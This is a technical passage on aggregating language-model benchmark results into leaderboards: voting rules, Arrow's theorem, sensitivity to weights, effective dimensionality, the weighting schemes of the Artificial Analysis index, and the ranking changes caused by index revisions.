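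Average rank uses only the order of the scores and treats every step in that order as equally large. *Absolute Ranking* (2024), a paper on comparing optimisation algorithms, points out that neighbours end up 1 apart however close or far apart their raw results were. Trailing Q by one point on Office therefore hurts R's average rank as much as trailing P by 18 points in Maths.

Win rate makes the same assumption, because it is average rank in another form. A model ranked r out of m models has beaten m − r of them, so its win rate is (m − average rank) / (m − 1) if there are no ties or missing results. For Q, that is (3 − 1.67) / 2, or 67%. Voting theorists call the equivalent points system the Borda count.

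Pairwise majority uses even less information. Whether Q ranks above R depends only on the number of benchmarks where Q scores higher, so other models can't affect the comparison. However, the comparisons may not produce a consistent ranking.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can have every property one would like. Zhang and Hardt restate the theorem with benchmarks as the voters and models as the candidates. Each benchmark ranks the models, and a rule combines these rankings into a final one, which must be a proper order without circles. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

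- **Non-dictatorship.** No single benchmark settles the final order regardless of the others.
- **Pareto efficiency.** If every benchmark ranks A above B, the final ranking does too.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The final order of A and B depends only on how each benchmark orders those two. Adding or removing a third model can't change it.
- **Universality.** The rule works for every possible combination of rankings, with at least three benchmarks and three models.

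A rule can meet three of the conditions if it violates the fourth. Ranking models on Maths alone meets every condition except non-dictatorship. Average rank and win rate violate independence.

The theorem covers only rules that start from rankings. The plain mean uses the scores themselves, so adding a model never changes the averages of the models already there. *Absolute Ranking* recommends this approach because benchmarks, unlike most elections, produce measured quantities. However, the mean assumes that points on different benchmarks are comparable, and Zhang and Hardt warn that a benchmark with a large scale can nearly determine the ranking by itself. Even on equal scales, the mean rewards progress on benchmarks where points are easy to gain. A change that preserves the order of models on every benchmark, such as compressing the scores on one of them, can still reorder the averages.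 Zhang and Hardt also measured how far such changes can move models in real suites.

### Three models, nine tasks and a newcomer

Zhang and Hardt use a small example to show how independence fails. Three models, here called T, U and V, are tested on nine tasks. Adding a fourth model, W, does not change the order of the other three on any task.

| Number of tasks | Order before, best first | Order after |
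|---|---|---|
| 4 | T, U, V | T, U, W, V |
| 3 | U, V, T | U, W, V, T |
| 2 | V, T, U | V, T, U, W |

Before W joins, T beats two models on each of the first four tasks and one on each of the last two, for 10 wins. U also has 10, and V has 7. Zhang and Hardt divide by 27, nine tasks times three models, so T and U tie with a win rate of 10/27. (They count a model's comparison with itself as one it doesn't win, which makes the rates lower but leaves the order alone.)

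With W included, U has 19 wins out of 36, T has 16, W has 10 and V has 9. The paper prints 17/36 for T, which should be 16/36. U now leads clearly because it beats W on all nine tasks, while T beats W on only six. T still beats U on six of the nine tasks.

W only breaks a tie here, but adding a tenth task can produce a full reversal. If that task ranks the models in the order T, U, V, W, then T leads U by 12 wins to 11 before W joins and trails by 19 to 21 afterwards. A developer could therefore lose first place because someone else released a mediocre model.

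Pairwise majority doesn't produce a ranking on the original nine tasks. T beats U by 6 tasks to 3, U beats V by 7 to 2, and V beats T by 5 to 4. Whichever model the evaluator puts first, another model beats it on most of the tasks. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the French mathematician who described the problem in 1785.

### How orderly real results are

Arrow's theorem shows that problems can occur, but not how often. Of the 216 ways three voters can rank three candidates, only 12 produce a majority cycle. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) therefore questions the universality condition. A rule for benchmarks has to work only for the patterns that real models produce, which are more regular than the full set of possibilities.

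Their study combines metrics, such as accuracy, running time and answer length, rather than benchmarks. Each metric acts as a voter and ranks the models within one of MMLU's 57 subjects at a time. The study tests, for example, whether accuracy and speed can be combined sensibly in formal logic. The same mathematics applies to combining benchmarks, but the frequencies found in this study may not hold there.

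They used HELM's published results for MMLU and first looked for failures. In formal logic, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. They found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. They also ranked models by average rank and found 44 subjects in which adding a model changed the order of two others. In world history, adding Llama 2 to a list of 15 models moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude 3 Opus, which therefore dropped a place on time.

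They then tested for conditions that rule cycles out. The best known is single-peakedness, which the economist Duncan Black studied in 1948. Rankings are single-peaked if the models can be placed along a line so that each voter has a favourite point and ranks models lower the further they are from it in either direction. In politics the line might run from left to right, and for models from small and fast to large and accurate. If the rankings are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, pairwise majority always gives a proper ranking and meets all of Arrow's conditions except universality.

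Their example compares two versions of GPT-4, from June and November 2023, with GPT-3.5 on questions about human ageing. The November version ranks first on accuracy, GPT-3.5 on time, and the June version on length. All three rankings are consistent with ordering the models along a line with the June version in the middle, so majority voting produces a ranking without cycles. The June version comes first because it beats each of the others on two of the three metrics.

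Gordienko and colleagues tried 83 sets of models with 42 sets of metrics, giving 3,486 settings. In 1,426 (41%), the rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects. Counting each subject in each setting separately, majority voting gave a proper ranking 93.65% of the time, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. These results are compatible with cycles in 51 subjects, because a subject counted towards the 51 if the earlier search found even one cycle in it.

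These figures are too optimistic for anyone combining measures that truly differ, because four of the six metrics are versions of accuracy that vary only in how strictly they match the answer's text. In 411 of the 415 settings that used only those accuracy metrics, the rankings were single-peaked in every subject. With one accuracy metric plus time and length, the rankings for a subject were single-peaked only 40% of the time, and majority voting gave a proper ranking 81% of the time. Most of the sets of models were also small. Larger sets met the conditions less often, and a leaderboard with fifty models has many more chances to contain a cycle.

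Results were also weaker on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection used in machine learning, where only four datasets met any of the paper's conditions. Majority voting still produced a proper ranking on 40 of the 80, which is possible because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. On another 21, one model beat every other, but the rest of the ranking contained a cycle.

Gordienko and colleagues suggest checking whether majority voting gives a complete ranking and, if it does, publishing it. If it doesn't, one model may still beat all the others. Failing that, the evaluator can report the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, and let users choose within the group by what they care about. This produced a shorter list for 18 of the 19 remaining OpenML datasets.

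Their study gives no comparable count for benchmarks as voters. Benchmarks of ability usually agree with each other more than accuracy and speed do, so cycles among models of clearly different strength are probably rarer. This reasoning doesn't apply to close competitors, because noise alone can change their order from one benchmark to the next.

### Kemeny consensus and other voting rules

If majority voting produces a cycle, the evaluator can use the Kemeny consensus, the ranking that contradicts the benchmarks least. To find it, the evaluator takes each possible order of the models, counts every case where a benchmark ranks a pair the other way, and picks the order with the lowest total. In the nine-task example, the order T, U, V contradicts three tasks on T and U, two on U and V and five on T and V, for a total of 10. Every other order has at least 12. The consensus therefore overrides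 the narrowest majority in the cycle, V's win over T by 5 tasks to 4. When W joins, the best order is T, U, W, V, so the original three keep their relative order. Arrow's theorem implies that in some other cases, adding a model will change the order of the existing ones.

Colombo and colleagues recommend the Kemeny consensus for benchmarks, but it is hard to compute. Ten models can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways and twenty in more than two quintillion, and no known method is fast in every case. They therefore approximated it with the Borda count in their experiments, so their results are evidence about ranking models by average rank.

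Ranking systems by mean score and by average rank often gives a similar broad order. The Kendall correlation between the two rankings was 0.92 for 105 systems on GLUE, 0.91 for 24 systems on SuperGLUE and 0.82 for 15 systems on XTREME, a multilingual suite. This means the two rules disagree on the order of 4% of pairs of systems on GLUE and 9% on XTREME. Both rules put the same system first on all three suites, but the system ranked third on XTREME by mean score was sixth by average rank.

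They also simulated 20 tasks and reversed the true order of the models on some of them. The mean gave a badly wrong ranking after two to five reversals, while their most robust rank-based method did so only after ten or eleven. The rank-based method therefore has an advantage if a few benchmarks are broken. However, in most of the simulations, scores were also more spread out on the reversed tasks than on the others, which gave the reversed tasks extra influence on the mean.

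*Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) offers eight voting rules and lets users choose according to their needs. Plurality counts only first places. The threshold rule first compares how many last places each model has, which suits someone who wants to avoid a model that fails badly at anything. The Copeland rule takes the number of opponents a model beats by majority and subtracts the number that beat it.

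On GLUE, some of these rules raised the human baseline by up to 13 places compared with the mean. Plurality put humans second because they came first on several tasks and their weaker results on other tasks didn't count. But plurality is a poor way to order a whole leaderboard because most systems never come first. On GLUE, it left 25 of the 30 systems tied.

Rofin and colleagues also built leaderboards by adding one system at a time, and counted how often a new system changed the order of those already ranked. This never happened with the mean or the geometric mean. On GLUE, it happened an average of 2.8 times with Copeland and 8.0 times with Borda, so independence fails often enough to affect an ordinary leaderboard.

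The paper's rank correlations are much less reliable. On SuperGLUE, it reports that Borda and the mean select the same top five and the same bottom seven out of 22 systems. With that much agreement, the Kendall correlation must be at least 0.34, but the paper gives 0.24. Its low correlations are therefore not good evidence that the two rules produce nearly unrelated rankings, and the figures from Colombo and colleagues are a better guide.

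### The rules in use

HELM, the best-known suite to rank models by win rate, switched to mean scores for new leaderboards in March 2025, starting with HELM Capabilities, which covers knowledge, reasoning, instruction following, dialogue and mathematics. Stanford CRFM made the change because a model's win rate depends on which other models are on the list, and because small changes in a score can reverse two models' places. To average the scores, it only had to convert the dialogue benchmark's 1 to 10 scale, because the other four benchmarks already used 0 to 1. Later leaderboards, such as Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), also report mean scores. HELM will probably not change its method again, because its *Maintenance Mode Policy* rules out new evaluations on its leaderboards.

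Other suites combine scores differently. Hugging Face's 2024 leaderboard averaged scores after adjusting them for random guessing, Artificial Analysis uses a weighted mean, and Epoch AI fits a common scale to the scores. MTEB, which tests models that turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, ranks models by Borda count, according to Gordienko and colleagues.

HELM's leaderboard for long documents, from September 2025, shows how much the choice of method can matter. Stanford CRFM ranks 11 models by their mean score on five benchmarks. The table adds the average rank calculated from the same results, with tied models sharing the average of their places.

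| Model | Mean score | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 53.0 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52.7 | 4.0 |
| Palmyra X5 | 52.5 | 4.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 51.9 | 3.8 |

GPT-4.1 comes first and the same five models lead whether models are ranked by mean score or by average rank. But GPT-4.1 mini is second by mean score and fifth by average rank, while Llama 4 Maverick is fifth and second. The benchmark on summarising novels has little influence on the mean because all 11 scores lie between 11.0 and 17.6. The one on answering questions from several documents, where scores run from 35 to 70, has about five times as much influence, and GPT-4.1 mini is strong on it. Average rank treats the two benchmarks equally, which helps Llama 4 Maverick.

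Average rank has the faults that led HELM to drop win rate. On a benchmark that requires finding one of several similar passages in a long conversation, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 21.6, Llama 4 Maverick 21.5 and GPT-4.1 21.4, so a difference of a tenth of a point changes a model's rank by a full place. Removing Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a weaker model, from the list turns Llama 4 Maverick's lead over Gemini 2.0 Flash in average rank into a tie. The mean doesn't have this problem, but it separates second place from fifth by only about one point, and each benchmark has just 100 items, so neither rule can reliably order those four models.

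## How coverage and weights change the ranking

After choosing a rule for combining scores, such as the weighted mean, an evaluator still has to decide which benchmarks to include and how much weight to give each. Choosing what to include is part of choosing the weights, because leaving a benchmark out is the same as giving it a weight of zero.

Changing the weights can reverse the order of two models only if each model leads on at least one benchmark. Suppose model A leads model B by g points on one benchmark and by h points on another, where a negative number means A trails. Moving a share δ of the total weight from the first benchmark to the second changes A's lead in the weighted average by δ(h − g).

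In the invented suite of maths, coding and reading, B's average is 2 points above A's, but A is 6 points ahead in maths. A and B tie if maths counts twice as much as each of the other benchmarks, and A comes first if maths counts for more than that. C overtakes B only if reading counts more than 5.5 times as much as each of the others.

### Diversity and sensitivity

Zhang and Hardt measured how far such changes can go in real suites. They began with how much a suite's tasks disagree. For n tasks and m models, let Rᵢ be the sum of model i's ranks on all the tasks, and R̄ the average of these sums. Their measure of diversity is

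W = 1 − 12 Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / (n²(m³ − m))

Diversity is 0 if every task ranks the models in the same order and close to 1 if the rankings are unrelated. In the invented suite, models A, B, C and D have rank sums of 7, 5, 6 and 12, so the diversity is 0.36.

They then searched for changes that would disturb the final ranking as much as possible without changing the order of models on any task. For suites that average scores, they added label noise by replacing the correct answers to some items with random ones. Sensitivity is the share of model pairs that change order under the most damaging combination of noise levels. They also recorded the furthest that any model moved in the ranking, as a share of the longest possible move.

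They applied this to seven suites, and the table shows the three whose exact figures they discuss. The Open LLM Leaderboard in the table is the first version, from 2023.

| Suite | Tasks | Models | Diversity | Pairs reversed | Largest move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 8 | 28 | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 9 | 87 | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 100 | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

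On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the noise reversed the order of more than half of all model pairs, so the new ranking had a Kendall correlation of about −0.08 with the old one. One model moved about 85 places. SuperGLUE's tasks all test language understanding and mostly rank models similarly, while the leaderboard combined tests of common sense, mathematics, science and truthfulness.

The correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.96, or 0.77 when sensitivity was measured by the largest move in rank. Zhang and Hardt conclude that evaluators must accept less stability to get more diversity.

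As a control, they split ImageNet's 1,000 image classes at random into 20 groups and treated each group as a task. The same search hardly changed the ranking of 112 models, so the procedure doesn't scramble every ranking. But random groups from one benchmark are almost bound to rank models similarly, so the control can't show whether the changes made to a suite of different tasks were reasonable.

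### What an "irrelevant" change does

Zhang and Hardt call the added noise an irrelevant change because it doesn't affect which model is better at the task. If a share α of the answers stays intact, a model that scored s can expect

αs + (1 − α)p

where p is the score that any model gets against random answers. The second term is the same for every model. A gap of s₁ − s₂ between two models therefore shrinks to α(s₁ − s₂), and in the average this is the same as multiplying the task's weight by α.

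The experiment is therefore about weights. Adding noise to a mathematics test does not affect the order of models in mathematics, but giving mathematics less weight matters to anyone who cares about the subject.

The range of weights was also extreme. The search could reduce α to 0.01, or lower if the tasks' scores had very different spreads, so one task could count a hundred times as much as another. In a suite of six, a task with weight 1 among five with weight 0.01 has 95% of the total weight, so the combined ranking is almost the same as that task's own ranking. Sensitivity is therefore roughly at least as large as the disagreement between the original ranking and the ranking from the task that differs most from it. Since diversity also measures disagreement between tasks, the definitions nearly guarantee a strong correlation between diversity and sensitivity. The plot also includes two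 artificial suites, one made of copies of a single task and one of random scores, which would be expected at opposite ends of any such line.

When no task could count more than twice as much as another, the worst case for the Open LLM Leaderboard fell from 54% of model pairs reversed to 13%. This corresponds to a Kendall correlation of 0.74 with the equally weighted ranking, although one model still moved about 45 places. With a tenfold limit, the largest move in the real suites ranged from 18% to 71% of the possible distance. Twofold differences in weight are common in practice, so these results don't depend on unrealistic weights. They are worst cases, though, and most weights within the limit would change the ranking less.

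Some of the leaderboard's diversity comes from the choice of models. To exclude unreliable entries, Zhang and Hardt kept only the 100 models with the highest averages out of thousands. These models have similar averages, so one that leads another on some benchmarks tends to trail it on others.

Zhang and Hardt tested a different change on eleven suites that rank by win rate. They took the top fifth of the models in each suite and searched the remaining models for additions that would reorder them, which Arrow's theorem allows for rules of this kind. The correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.61, or 0.50 when sensitivity was measured by the largest move of any one model. In more than half of the suites, a model moved at least half the possible distance. In seven of the eleven suites, though, half the distance is only two places, because each suite covers 26 image-generating models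 and the top fifth is five of them. Zhang and Hardt also had to estimate missing scores to calculate diversity, which may have weakened the correlation.

### Effective dimensionality

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, studied the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose six benchmarks are IFEval (following instructions), GPQA (science), MATH (competition problems), BIG-Bench Hard or BBH (difficult reasoning tasks), MuSR (reasoning over long stories) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU).

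To estimate how many independent ways of telling models apart these scores contain, Sha and Zhao put them in a table with a row for each benchmark and a column for each model, and subtracted each row's mean. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, then finds independent directions along which the models differ. Each direction has a singular value σ, and σ² is proportional to the amount of variation in that direction. The effective dimensionality is

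ED = (Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴

If λᵢ is direction i's share of the variation, this equals 1 / Σλᵢ². It is 1 if all the variation lies in one direction, and K if K directions share it equally.

For two benchmarks with equal spread and a correlation of r, the formula for effective dimensionality reduces to 2 / (1 + r²). Uncorrelated benchmarks give 2, a correlation of 0.5 gives 1.6, and a correlation of 0.96 gives 1.04. The sign of r makes no difference, so two benchmarks that rank models in nearly opposite orders also give a value close to 1.

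Across 4,576 models, the six benchmarks scored 1.7, and in seven subgroups of models the figure ranged from 1.5 to 2.2. A single direction accounted for 76% of the variation. Some of this apparent redundancy may come from differences in the benchmarks' spread, which the method doesn't equalise. For example, two uncorrelated benchmarks would score 2 if their standard deviations were equal, but 1.47 if they were 10 and 5 points.

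This finding of redundancy seems to conflict with Zhang and Hardt's finding of diversity. The benchmarks differ, but the choice of models also affects the result. A leaderboard with thousands of models includes many weak ones that do badly at everything, which makes the benchmarks look alike. When Sha and Zhao sorted the models by average score and looked at 500 at a time, the effective dimensionality was 2.65 among the weakest, 1.40 in the upper middle and 2.52 among the strongest. They suggest that it rose among the strongest because their developers had followed different training strategies. The suite therefore distinguishes the strongest models, which most people want to compare, in more ways than the overall figure implies.

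### Two benchmarks that almost agree

BBH and MMLU-Pro had a Spearman correlation of 0.96, so a third of the leaderboard's weight went to two nearly identical rankings. Removing MMLU-Pro changed the effective dimensionality by less than 0.02, while removing IFEval changed it by 0.30, the most of any benchmark.

Removing MMLU-Pro did change the final ranking. The Kendall correlation with the original ranking was 0.946 and nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten, but the leader fell to fourth. About a third of the models (1,477) moved by more than 100 places. A benchmark can be almost redundant across thousands of models and still determine which of several models with similar scores comes first. Dropping a benchmark also shifts its weight to those that remain.

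Sha and Zhao found that the four benchmarks that best reproduce the full ranking are IFEval, BBH, MATH and MMLU-Pro, with a correlation of 0.943. The worst four reached 0.764. The best set includes both near-duplicates because the full ranking counts what they have in common twice, so agreement with a full suite is weak evidence that a smaller one is balanced. When Sha and Zhao instead chose three benchmarks for their independence (IFEval, MATH and MuSR), the correlation was 0.837 and only five of the top ten models stayed in the top ten.

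A high correlation also doesn't prove that two benchmarks test the same ability. Current models may tend to be good or bad at both, and a new training method could improve scores on one but not the other. An evaluator can keep both and give each half the usual weight. This still averages out their noise without counting a shared signal twice.

### Random weights

Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 random sets of weights, rather than searching for the most damaging set, and counted how often a different model came first. They used a Dirichlet distribution, which produces weights that add up to 1 and has a setting for how close they stay to equal. With six benchmarks, the average weight is 16.7% whatever the setting. The standard deviations below follow from the distribution's formula.

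| Setting | Standard deviation of a weight (points) | Different leader |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 63% |
| 1 | 14 | 38% |
| 5 | 7 | 19% |
| 10 | 5 | 12% |

At a setting of 1, every possible set of weights is equally likely. The largest weight in a set then averages about 41% and the smallest about 3%, which is more uneven than most evaluators would choose. Twenty-three models came first in at least one draw. At a setting of 10, most weights lie between 12% and 21%, and the original leader kept first place in 88% of draws.

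These percentages concern first place only. Because a leaderboard with thousands of entries contains many variants of the same few models, a new leader may be a variant that users could hardly tell apart from the old one. The percentages are evidence against treating first place as a fact about the models, but they don't show that strong and weak models trade places.

The model that ranked first under equal weights ranked 441st on MATH. That is still in the top tenth, but someone choosing a model for mathematics could find 440 better ones by that benchmark.

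### Topics are a poor guide to coverage

Adding benchmarks on more subjects broadens coverage but doesn't necessarily reveal new differences between models. MMLU-Pro has 14 subjects, from biology to economics, and the correlation between model rankings on any two of them averages 0.95. Its effective dimensionality at the subject level is 1.1. Sha and Zhao found that the 20 categories of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models can operate software tools, fall into seven groups, one of which consists of simple calls in Python, Java and JavaScript.

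BigCodeBench, by contrast, covers only practical coding but has an effective dimensionality of 29 when every task counts as a separate row. This figure is an upper bound, because right-or-wrong results contain noise that looks like extra directions. Sha and Zhao found that only about eight directions exceeded what shuffled data produced, and two or three reappeared reliably when they split the models into halves. Eight is still far more than the one direction they found for the function-calling leaderboard.

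The software libraries that BigCodeBench tasks use contribute little to the benchmark's variety. A hundred tasks that all use one library had an effective dimensionality of about 18, and a hundred spread over seven libraries had 19. A hundred tasks that the same models tended to fail had about 10. Sha and Zhao attribute the difference to the logic of the tasks, though the features they could measure explained only 11% of the variation in how strongly tasks were correlated. An evaluator therefore has to run models on a candidate benchmark to learn what it adds. Sha and Zhao suggest a warning level of 0.7 for the candidate's correlation with any benchmark already in the suite, and treat anything above 0.9 as redundant.

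### When two benchmarks pull apart

If two benchmarks have a negative correlation, no composite can follow both closely. Suppose s₁ and s₂ are the scores on the two benchmarks and c is the composite, all rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let ρ be the correlation between s₁ and s₂. The correlation of c with s₁ plus its correlation with s₂ equals the covariance of c with s₁ + s₂. Because c has a standard deviation of 1, this covariance can't exceed the standard deviation of s₁ + s₂, which is √(2 + 2ρ). The lower of the two correlations is at most half of that:

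√(2 + 2ρ) / 2 = √((1 + ρ) / 2)

The equally weighted average of the two benchmarks reaches this limit. Sha and Zhao prove the result for composites of only those two, but the same argument holds when the composite also includes other benchmarks. The limit is 0.99 when the two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.96, 0.87 when it is 0.5, and 0.71 when it is 0.

MATH and MuSR, for example, had a correlation of −0.64, so a composite that served both equally could correlate with each at no more than 0.42, which would make it a weak guide to either. But the negative correlation appeared only in a subset of 188 models, many of them well known, for which detailed scores were available. Across all 4,576 models, the correlation was about +0.5, and every pair of benchmarks on the leaderboard correlated positively.

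Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal to model size in their introduction, but their results don't support size as the full explanation. After they adjusted for it, the correlation was still −0.63 in the subset and +0.32 in the full leaderboard, so how models came to be in the subset must also matter. The limit is mathematically sound and could apply to a short list of similar models, but the example is weak evidence of a general trade-off between mathematics and story reasoning.

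### Ways to set the weights

When all benchmarks have equal weight, the ranking depends on how the material is divided into benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two doubles its influence, and including two near-duplicates has almost the same effect.

Weighting by domain avoids this by fixing each domain's share in advance. Version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, current since November 2026, gives four domains 25% each and divides each share among two or three evaluations.

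| Domain | Evaluation | What models do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 91 tasks from long business projects | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | 657 workflows in simulated business software | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | 100 tasks based on long documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 changes to open-source projects | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 tasks using a computer's command line | 10% |
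| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 research tasks using the command line | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | 40 research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 3,000 factual questions | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | 1,000 expert-level questions | 10% |

AA-Omniscience contributes 10% for accuracy and 5% for abstaining instead of guessing. Artificial Analysis also chooses each benchmark's domain. In October 2026, it moved GDP.pdf from the general domain to knowledge work and halved its weight.

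Units and item selection also affect how much a benchmark counts, in addition to its printed weight. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which Artificial Analysis converts by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A lead of 100 Elo points therefore adds 5 points on the component and, at a 15% weight, 0.75 on the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would have doubled that effect, as would a 30% weight. For CritPt, Artificial Analysis removed the 30 of 70 questions that seven leading models had solved in every attempt. If two models would both solve all 30, removing them makes the gap between their scores 1.75 times as large.

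An evaluator can also weight benchmarks by how informative they are. Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, calculates a weight for each of 452 public benchmarks as

discrimination × coverage × recency

Discrimination is the spread of scores among the ten best recent models, coverage is the share of recent models with a reported score, and recency measures how new those models are. Each runs from 0 to 1, and the three are multiplied to give the benchmark's weight. A benchmark with values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 gets a weight of 0.054, even though it separates the best models well. This scheme phases out saturated benchmarks without anyone having to decide when to drop them.

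However, a wide spread of scores can come from noise. If ten equally good models each have a 60% chance of answering any question correctly, and their errors are independent, their scores have a standard deviation of about 7.7 points on a 40-question benchmark and 1.5 points on one with 1,000 questions. Hudson's rule would treat the small benchmark as five times as discriminating, although the spread on both is only noise. Dividing the spread by an estimate of the noise, as Heineman and colleagues do when they filter subtasks, would correct this. Developers can also influence the weights through the coverage factor, since they decide which results to report. Hudson acknowledges that a specialised test of legal compliance with few reported scores would receive little weight, even if it suited a bank perfectly.

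### Weights from real work

A buyer may care more about which tasks employees perform than about which benchmarks separate models. Artificial Analysis sets the weights in its indexes for law, finance and other fields by how often each kind of task occurs in that field, using a list of work activities in the style of O\*NET, an American database of occupations.

| Component | Finance | Operations | Law | Healthcare | Engineering | Economics |
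|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the field | 25 | 25 | 30 | 25 | 30 | 30 |
| Business projects | 30 | 30 | 25 | 25 | 15 | 30 |
| Reasoning | 15 | – | 15 | 10 | 20 | 25 |
| Not guessing | 15 | 5 | 15 | 10 | – | – |
| Software workflows | 10 | 35 | 5 | 15 | – | – |
| Long documents | 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 | – | 15 |
| Science and coding | – | – | – | – | 35 | – |

Weighting tasks by frequency gives people outside the company a reason for the weights that they can dispute. A hospital, for example, can object that reading long patient records deserves more than 15%. But a frequent task isn't always more important than a rare one, where mistakes may do more harm.

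Weights also can't make up for missing tests. AA-Briefcase measures project work in every field, so the same score represents pharmacy workflows in the healthcare index and legal case preparation in the law index. AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience together make up at least 60% of every index except engineering. Hudson sorted benchmarks into 41 work activities from O\*NET and found no public benchmarks for physical or managerial activities, so those activities can't affect the ranking, however common they are.

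The remaining option is to let users choose. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* links to a tool that recommends models according to a user's priorities among intelligence, speed and cost, and to another for building a custom benchmark. The choice can greatly affect the score of a model that is stronger in some domains than others. Raschka gives Mistral Large 4 scores of 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general questions, with a total of 26.0. Putting half the weight on knowledge work and splitting the rest equally would raise the total to 30.9, while putting half on science instead would lower it to 21.7.

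When users choose their own weights, there is no longer a single public ranking, and they can easily pick weights that justify a decision they have already made. A buyer can guard against this by writing down the weights before looking at the scores.

### What happened when the index changed

Some models have scores under more than one version of the Intelligence Index, which shows how ordinary revisions affect a ranking. Between versions 4.1 and 4.3, about 40% of the weight moved to new or upgraded evaluations. The earlier scores below come from Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), except Claude Opus 5's, which Artificial Analysis (2026) published in August with a minor update, version 4.1.1. The later scores come from Artificial Analysis' announcement of version 4.3.

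| Model | July–August | September |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 47 |
| Kimi K3 | 57 | 44 |

All four scores fell by at least 10 points, but the order stayed the same. Models with closer scores changed places. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 4.2 on September 4, Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra. Three days later, version 4.3 replaced evaluations worth 15% of the weight, and the two models tied at 53. In October's version 5.0, Astra scored 57 and Fable 5.1 scored no more than 55.

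An earlier revision, version 4.0, moved Gemini 3 Pro from joint first place to third. Aigazine reported that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 both scored 73 under version 3.0, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70. Version 4.0 replaced MMLU-Pro and two tests of coding and mathematics with tests of office work, factual knowledge and physics research. GPT-5.2 then scored 51, Claude Opus 4.5 49 and Gemini 3 Pro 48.

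Revisions can change the gaps between models even more than their order. At the launch of version 5.0, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the best open-weights model, meaning one that anyone can download, trailed the overall leader by 12 points, compared with 3 under version 4.3. The release of that model's weights was planned but had not yet happened (the model was Kimi K3.1 Pro). The two newly added benchmarks, FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science, account for more than half of the 12 points.

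The top of version 5.0 was also close, with Claude Opus 5.5 scoring 58 and GPT-6 Astra 57. Opus 5.5 led on three of the nine evaluations, and five other models led on the remaining six. Astra beat Opus 5.5 on the science evaluations by 63% to 59% and by 72% to 61%, a lead of about 7 points in that domain. Because science counted for 25% of the total, Opus 5.5 must have led by an average of about 3.6 points in the other three domains. If science counted for about 35%, with the other domains sharing the rest equally, Astra would draw level. This figure is rough because the totals are rounded and Astra achieved its 72% at a lower effort setting than the one behind its total. A weight of 35% would not be unusual, since Artificial Analysis gave 34% to its domain for agents between June and August.

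Noise alone could also account for the one-point lead. Three of the evaluations with large weights have only 40, 70 and 132 tasks. If each task counts as a single pass or fail, the choice of tasks in those three alone gives Opus 5.5's total a standard error of up to 1.3 points. The gap between the two models' totals has about the same standard error if their results on these tasks have a correlation of 0.5.

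To show how much a ranking depends on its weights, an evaluator can publish it alongside the share of reasonable weightings under which each model comes first. Sha and Zhao's random draws of weights provide a way to calculate that share. The case for ranking a model first is strong if it leads under nearly all of the weightings. If two models each lead under a substantial share, the choice between them depends on what the user needs.

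## Comparing models that took different tests

A weighted average needs a score for every model on every benchmark. An evaluator who runs all the tests can meet this condition for one version of an index, but not over several years, because benchmarks saturate. Epoch AI reports that the leading models tend to all score close to the maximum within one to three years. New benchmarks, meanwhile, can be too hard to distinguish between old models. GPT-2 was far more capable than the first GPT, but Ho and colleagues point out that both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may therefore share no benchmark that can measure the gap between them.

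The fifth premise of the argument for pooling is that evaluators can make scores comparable anyway.

### Averaging whatever is available

Here are three invented models, from the oldest (F) to the newest (H), on three invented benchmarks. Nobody ran F on the hard benchmark or H on the easy one.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average of available scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 82 | 50 | – | 66 |
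| G | 88 | 62 | 27 | 59 |
| H | – | 73 | 38 | 55.5 |

H beats G on both benchmarks they share, and G beats F on both of theirs. Ranking the models by average score reverses this order, because skipping the hard test raises F's average and skipping the easy one lowers H's.

In the table, G took all three tests, so an evaluator can use its results to work out how much harder one test is than another and correct the other models' scores. Comparing models only on benchmarks that all of them took would give the right order here, but it would discard four of the seven scores, and often no such benchmark exists.

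### Item response theory

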